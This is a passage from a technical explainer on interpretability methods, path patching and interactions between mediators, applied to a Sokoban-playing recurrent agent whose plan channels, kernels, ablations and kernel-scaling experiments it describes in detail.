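When the box has to go right, L is 4. If we replace *b* with its value from a level where the box has to go left, *g* changes accordingly and L falls to −4. This fall of 8 is the total effect of *b*, which influences the action both through *g* and directly.

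*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives a procedure for measuring one path, which it used on components of GPT-2 small. For the path through *g*, it works like this:

1. Run the base and the source, and store their values.
2. Run the base with *b* from the source, and note the value that *g* would take, which is −1.
3. Run the base again with its own *b*, but set *g* to the value from step 2.

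L is then 3 × (−1) + 1 = −2. To measure the other path, we swap *b* and hold *g* at its ordinary value.

| Path left open | L | Fall in L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Box plan to agent's step to action | −2 | 6 |
| Box plan straight to action | 2 | 2 |
| Both | −4 | 8 |

Three quarters of the effect passes through the agent's planned step. In mediation terms, the indirect effect through *g* is 6 and the direct effect is 2.

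In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. The experimenter names the paths expected to matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and checks how much of the behaviour remains. The number of paths doubles with each layer that adds its output to its input, so two such layers have four paths and nine have 512. The researchers also point out that the method can be used to find which parts matter, but not what those parts compute.

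### Why one swap may not be enough

The effects in the table add up because L is a simple sum. Suppose instead that picking up a key changes two units from 0 to 1. M is the feature we are testing, and R stands for everything that goes around it. We can put M's "key" value into a run without the key, or take it out of a run with the key:

| How later layers combine M and R | Putting M in | Taking M out |
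|---|---|---|
| They add them: L = −2 + 2M + 2R | L rises by 2 | L falls by 2 |
| They need both: L = −2 + 4MR | No change | L falls by 4 |
| Either is enough: L = −2 + 4 max(M, R) | L rises by 4 | No change |

An experimenter who made only one of these swaps could conclude that M has no effect or that it produces the whole effect, depending on the swap. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results an interaction. In GPT-2 small, putting one attention head's activation into a run with the wrong names raised the preference for the right name by 2.58, but taking the same head's activation out of an ordinary run lowered it by only 0.29.

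They prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers only add the two contributions, and that otherwise its size is limited by how far the swap moves the feature and everything around it. Closely matched levels, such as two mazes that differ by one wall, should therefore reduce the interaction. Making the swap in both directions takes little extra work and shows whether any interaction remains.

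### Labelling the Sokoban agent's channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced a chain from the screen to the action in the DRC agent that plays Sokoban. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It concerns the hidden state, which each layer passes to the next layer and reads again in the next round of computation. The hidden state has 32 channels in each of three layers, and the researchers inspected all 96 by eye:

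| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in a given direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, on every square | 4 |
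| Objects | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

They call the 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels *path channels*, because together these hold the agent's plan.

Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed, and the move then transfers to a short-term channel.

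To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activation from 17 facts about a square. Five described what was on the square, and 12 described later moves by the boxes or the agent. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using only the five present facts. For object channels, the figures were 0.77 and 0.71, so the present facts alone predicted them almost as well, as their label implies. The correlation using all 17 facts was 0.48 for the combined channels and 0.40 for channels without a label, so the evidence for the "combined" label is much weaker. The researchers regard all these figures as lower bounds because such simple predictions don't account for things like plans the agent considers and rejects.

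### Removing what the channels have stored

If path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the agent should play worse when those channels lose their stored values. To test this, the researchers started a copy of the network with an empty memory, showed it only the previous screen, and wrote the resulting activations into the chosen channels. The channels kept whatever the network can work out from that one screen but lost what it had built up from earlier ones.

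| Channels that lost their stored values | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | About 32% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% | About 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | About 69% |

Each fall is a share of the original solve rate. The last column applies these falls to the unedited agent's solve rate of 76.6 per cent on medium-difficulty levels.

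Comparing equal numbers of channels rules out the possibility that the path channels matter only because there are more of them. The researchers report only one random set of 37 channels, and repeating the draw would show how much the 41.3 per cent figure depends on which channels were included. The smaller fall for the other channels means that the agent can mostly manage with values it has just recomputed, not that those channels are unimportant.

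### High scores close to the action

The researchers also changed the channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different move. They tried this at 10,000 steps and counted a success if the agent took any of the alternative moves they aimed for:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box movement and agent movement | 88.1% |
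| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The last layers of the network read the move from the pooled channels, which get it from the local channels. Setting either group is almost the same as choosing the move by hand, so the results above do not rank the groups by how much they contribute to the agent's decisions.

A constructed policy shows why such a score says little about the decision. Let its last unit, *m*, be −1 or +1, and let

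P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−6m)

Setting *m* to +1 sends the agent right 99.8 per cent of the time, whether the earlier layers set *m* by planning a route, following a wall or copying a random number. The score at *m* is therefore the same for three policies that make their decisions in completely different ways.

The memory experiment supports this interpretation. The eight next-action channels have the highest intervention scores, but they are among the 37 channels whose stored values mattered least. The network recomputes the next action from the path channels, so storing it would add little.

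Studies of language models have found similar effects of depth. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), edits based on the input had larger effects in earlier layers, and edits based on the output had larger effects in later ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes SAE features that follow the input from those that affect the output. One feature responded strongly to "primary", but amplifying it heavily only made the model repeat "school".

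The same doubt applies to channel 121 of the maze network, because it lies in the last convolutional layer and its best label is "go up". A fair comparison is between features at the same depth. For an early feature, we can also check whether editing it changes the later ones. In Sokoban, we could edit the box-movement channels and see whether the next-action channels change to match. We could then repeat the edit while holding the next-action channels at their ordinary values. If the agent still changes its move, some of the effect doesn't pass through those channels.

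### Why the agent-movement channels score lower

The researchers attribute the 53.2 per cent score to steps on which the agent is pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels do not determine the move. They included these steps in the score. If an edit worked on 95 per cent of walking steps and 10 per cent of pushing steps, and half of all steps were pushes, the overall score would be 52.5 per cent. Reporting separate scores for walking and pushing steps would show whether the explanation is right.

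The 53.2 per cent score allows up to three attempts at each step, as the best-case scores of the earlier probes did. An average success rate of about 22 per cent could therefore produce it. The channels still did far better than Taufeeque and colleagues' agent-direction probes, which reached 20.7 per cent. For box directions, the channels led the probes by about 4 points, which is within the margins of error.

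### How the weights build a plan

Activations differ from board to board but the weights don't, so the researchers looked at the kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another.

Two convolutions with 4 by 4 kernels process the screen, and a 3 by 3 kernel passes the result to each channel. No nonlinear step comes between them, so the three combine into a single kernel, 4 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 9 squares wide, that maps the screen's colours directly to the channel. For a "box right" channel, this kernel activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, so it starts the plan from both the box and the target.

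On each pass, other kernels extend the plan by copying a channel's activation one square forward in the channel's direction and one square backward, so that the path from the box and the path from the target can meet. Kernels that connect channels for different directions produce turns. They are weaker, so the plan usually continues straight until something stops it.

At targets and obstacles, the screen kernels and the channels that mark fixed objects contribute negative values, which cancel the extension. If a path has run into a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase it, so another path can take its place.

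Sometimes two complete paths remain. Channels for different directions have negative connections to each other, so at any square the strongest direction suppresses the rest. The surviving box plan then passes to the agent-movement channels. The kernel from "box down" to "agent down", for example, shifts the activation up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

The researchers tested some of these connections by changing them. In a level with two equally good paths, they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, and both paths stayed active. This test removes the connections between the channels but leaves the channels in place, so it is more specific than removing a channel. They demonstrated it on a single level.

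To test pruning, they made a negative value positive and counted a success if the plan on the next square no longer weakened. This worked in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest that short-term negative values also help to choose between directions and to avoid getting boxes stuck, and they had not excluded those cases. In the slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues show a level in which the agent ignored a wall after they removed the negative values.

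The clear patterns come from averages over many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels between "box down" channels, most did not have the ideal pattern. The account therefore describes what the kernels do together and may not hold for an individual kernel.

### Predictions from the weights

The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and it fails on some much larger ones. The researchers found that the agent's plan fades as the plan gets longer, and they inferred that the kernels were only strong enough for the distances in training. If so, stronger kernels should let the plan reach further.

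Suppose each extension multiplies the activation by 0.85. The activation falls to 20% of its original value after 10 squares and 0.8% after 30. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.02, so the signal survives any distance. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.19, and the signal grows 185-fold over 30 squares. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but an overly strong signal could still outweigh the negative values that erase bad paths.

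Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 version of a level that it had previously solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The largest zigzag level it could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With a multiplier of 1.4, the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

The improvement on large boards is better evidence than another ablation would be. Almost any account in which the path channels matter predicts that the agent will play worse without them, but few predict that it will solve levels it used to fail when certain weights are strengthened. Suppose a drop in performance after ablation has a probability of 0.95 if the account is right and 0.70 if it is wrong. Observing the drop then multiplies the odds in favour of the account by about 1.4. If the corresponding probabilities for the improvement on large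 boards are 0.60 and 0.05, observing it multiplies the odds by 12.

The prediction only partly succeeded. The researchers multiplied all the kernels that update the hidden state, and this worked better than strengthening only the path channels' kernels, even though the account seems to favour the narrower change. The tests also cover few kinds of level. On boards of a new size, the researchers had to replace the agent's last layers, which accept only one size, with a small probe that predicts the original choice of move 77.9 per cent of the time. The results are therefore about the plan in the recurrent layers more than about the whole policy.

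A successful change to the weights can also install a new mechanism without revealing the old one. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small failing policies and asked it to repair them. One policy had to drive a car out of a valley, and its success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. But every repaired network implemented a textbook controller. The Sokoban change is less open to this objection because it only multiplies existing kernels by a single number, which leaves little room to add a new algorithm.

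The account also predicts that the agent will prefer whichever path connects to the target first, even though it usually takes the shortest one. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The agent completed both and chose the longer one, whose signal was stronger when it arrived. An agent that simply preferred short paths would have chosen the other. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, the agent chose the shorter. The test used one level and an artificial starting memory, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism determines the agent's choice of path in ordinary play.

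### Four more training runs

The researchers then examined four more agents, trained with different random seeds. They labelled the channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves. Each of the five agents had 28 to 38 channels for box or agent movement, including short-term and long-term ones. All had kernels that extend a path in both directions, and most had the pattern in which directions suppress each other.

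On the original agent, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for the movement channels. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the general design than for the exact number of channels. Training checkpoints also allow a comparison with an untrained network, in which the connections between directions were near zero. The suppression pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

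### What the account leaves out

Twenty-one channels still have no label. The researchers describe them in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They are confident that these channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next action almost perfectly. But the unlabelled channels could still affect the action in some other way. We could test this by changing them while holding the short-term path channels at their ordinary values. The researchers' claim is wrong if the action still changes.

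Some of the agent's behaviour is also still unexplained. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change the plan it chooses even when the best plan stays the same. Its paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets, but only when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.
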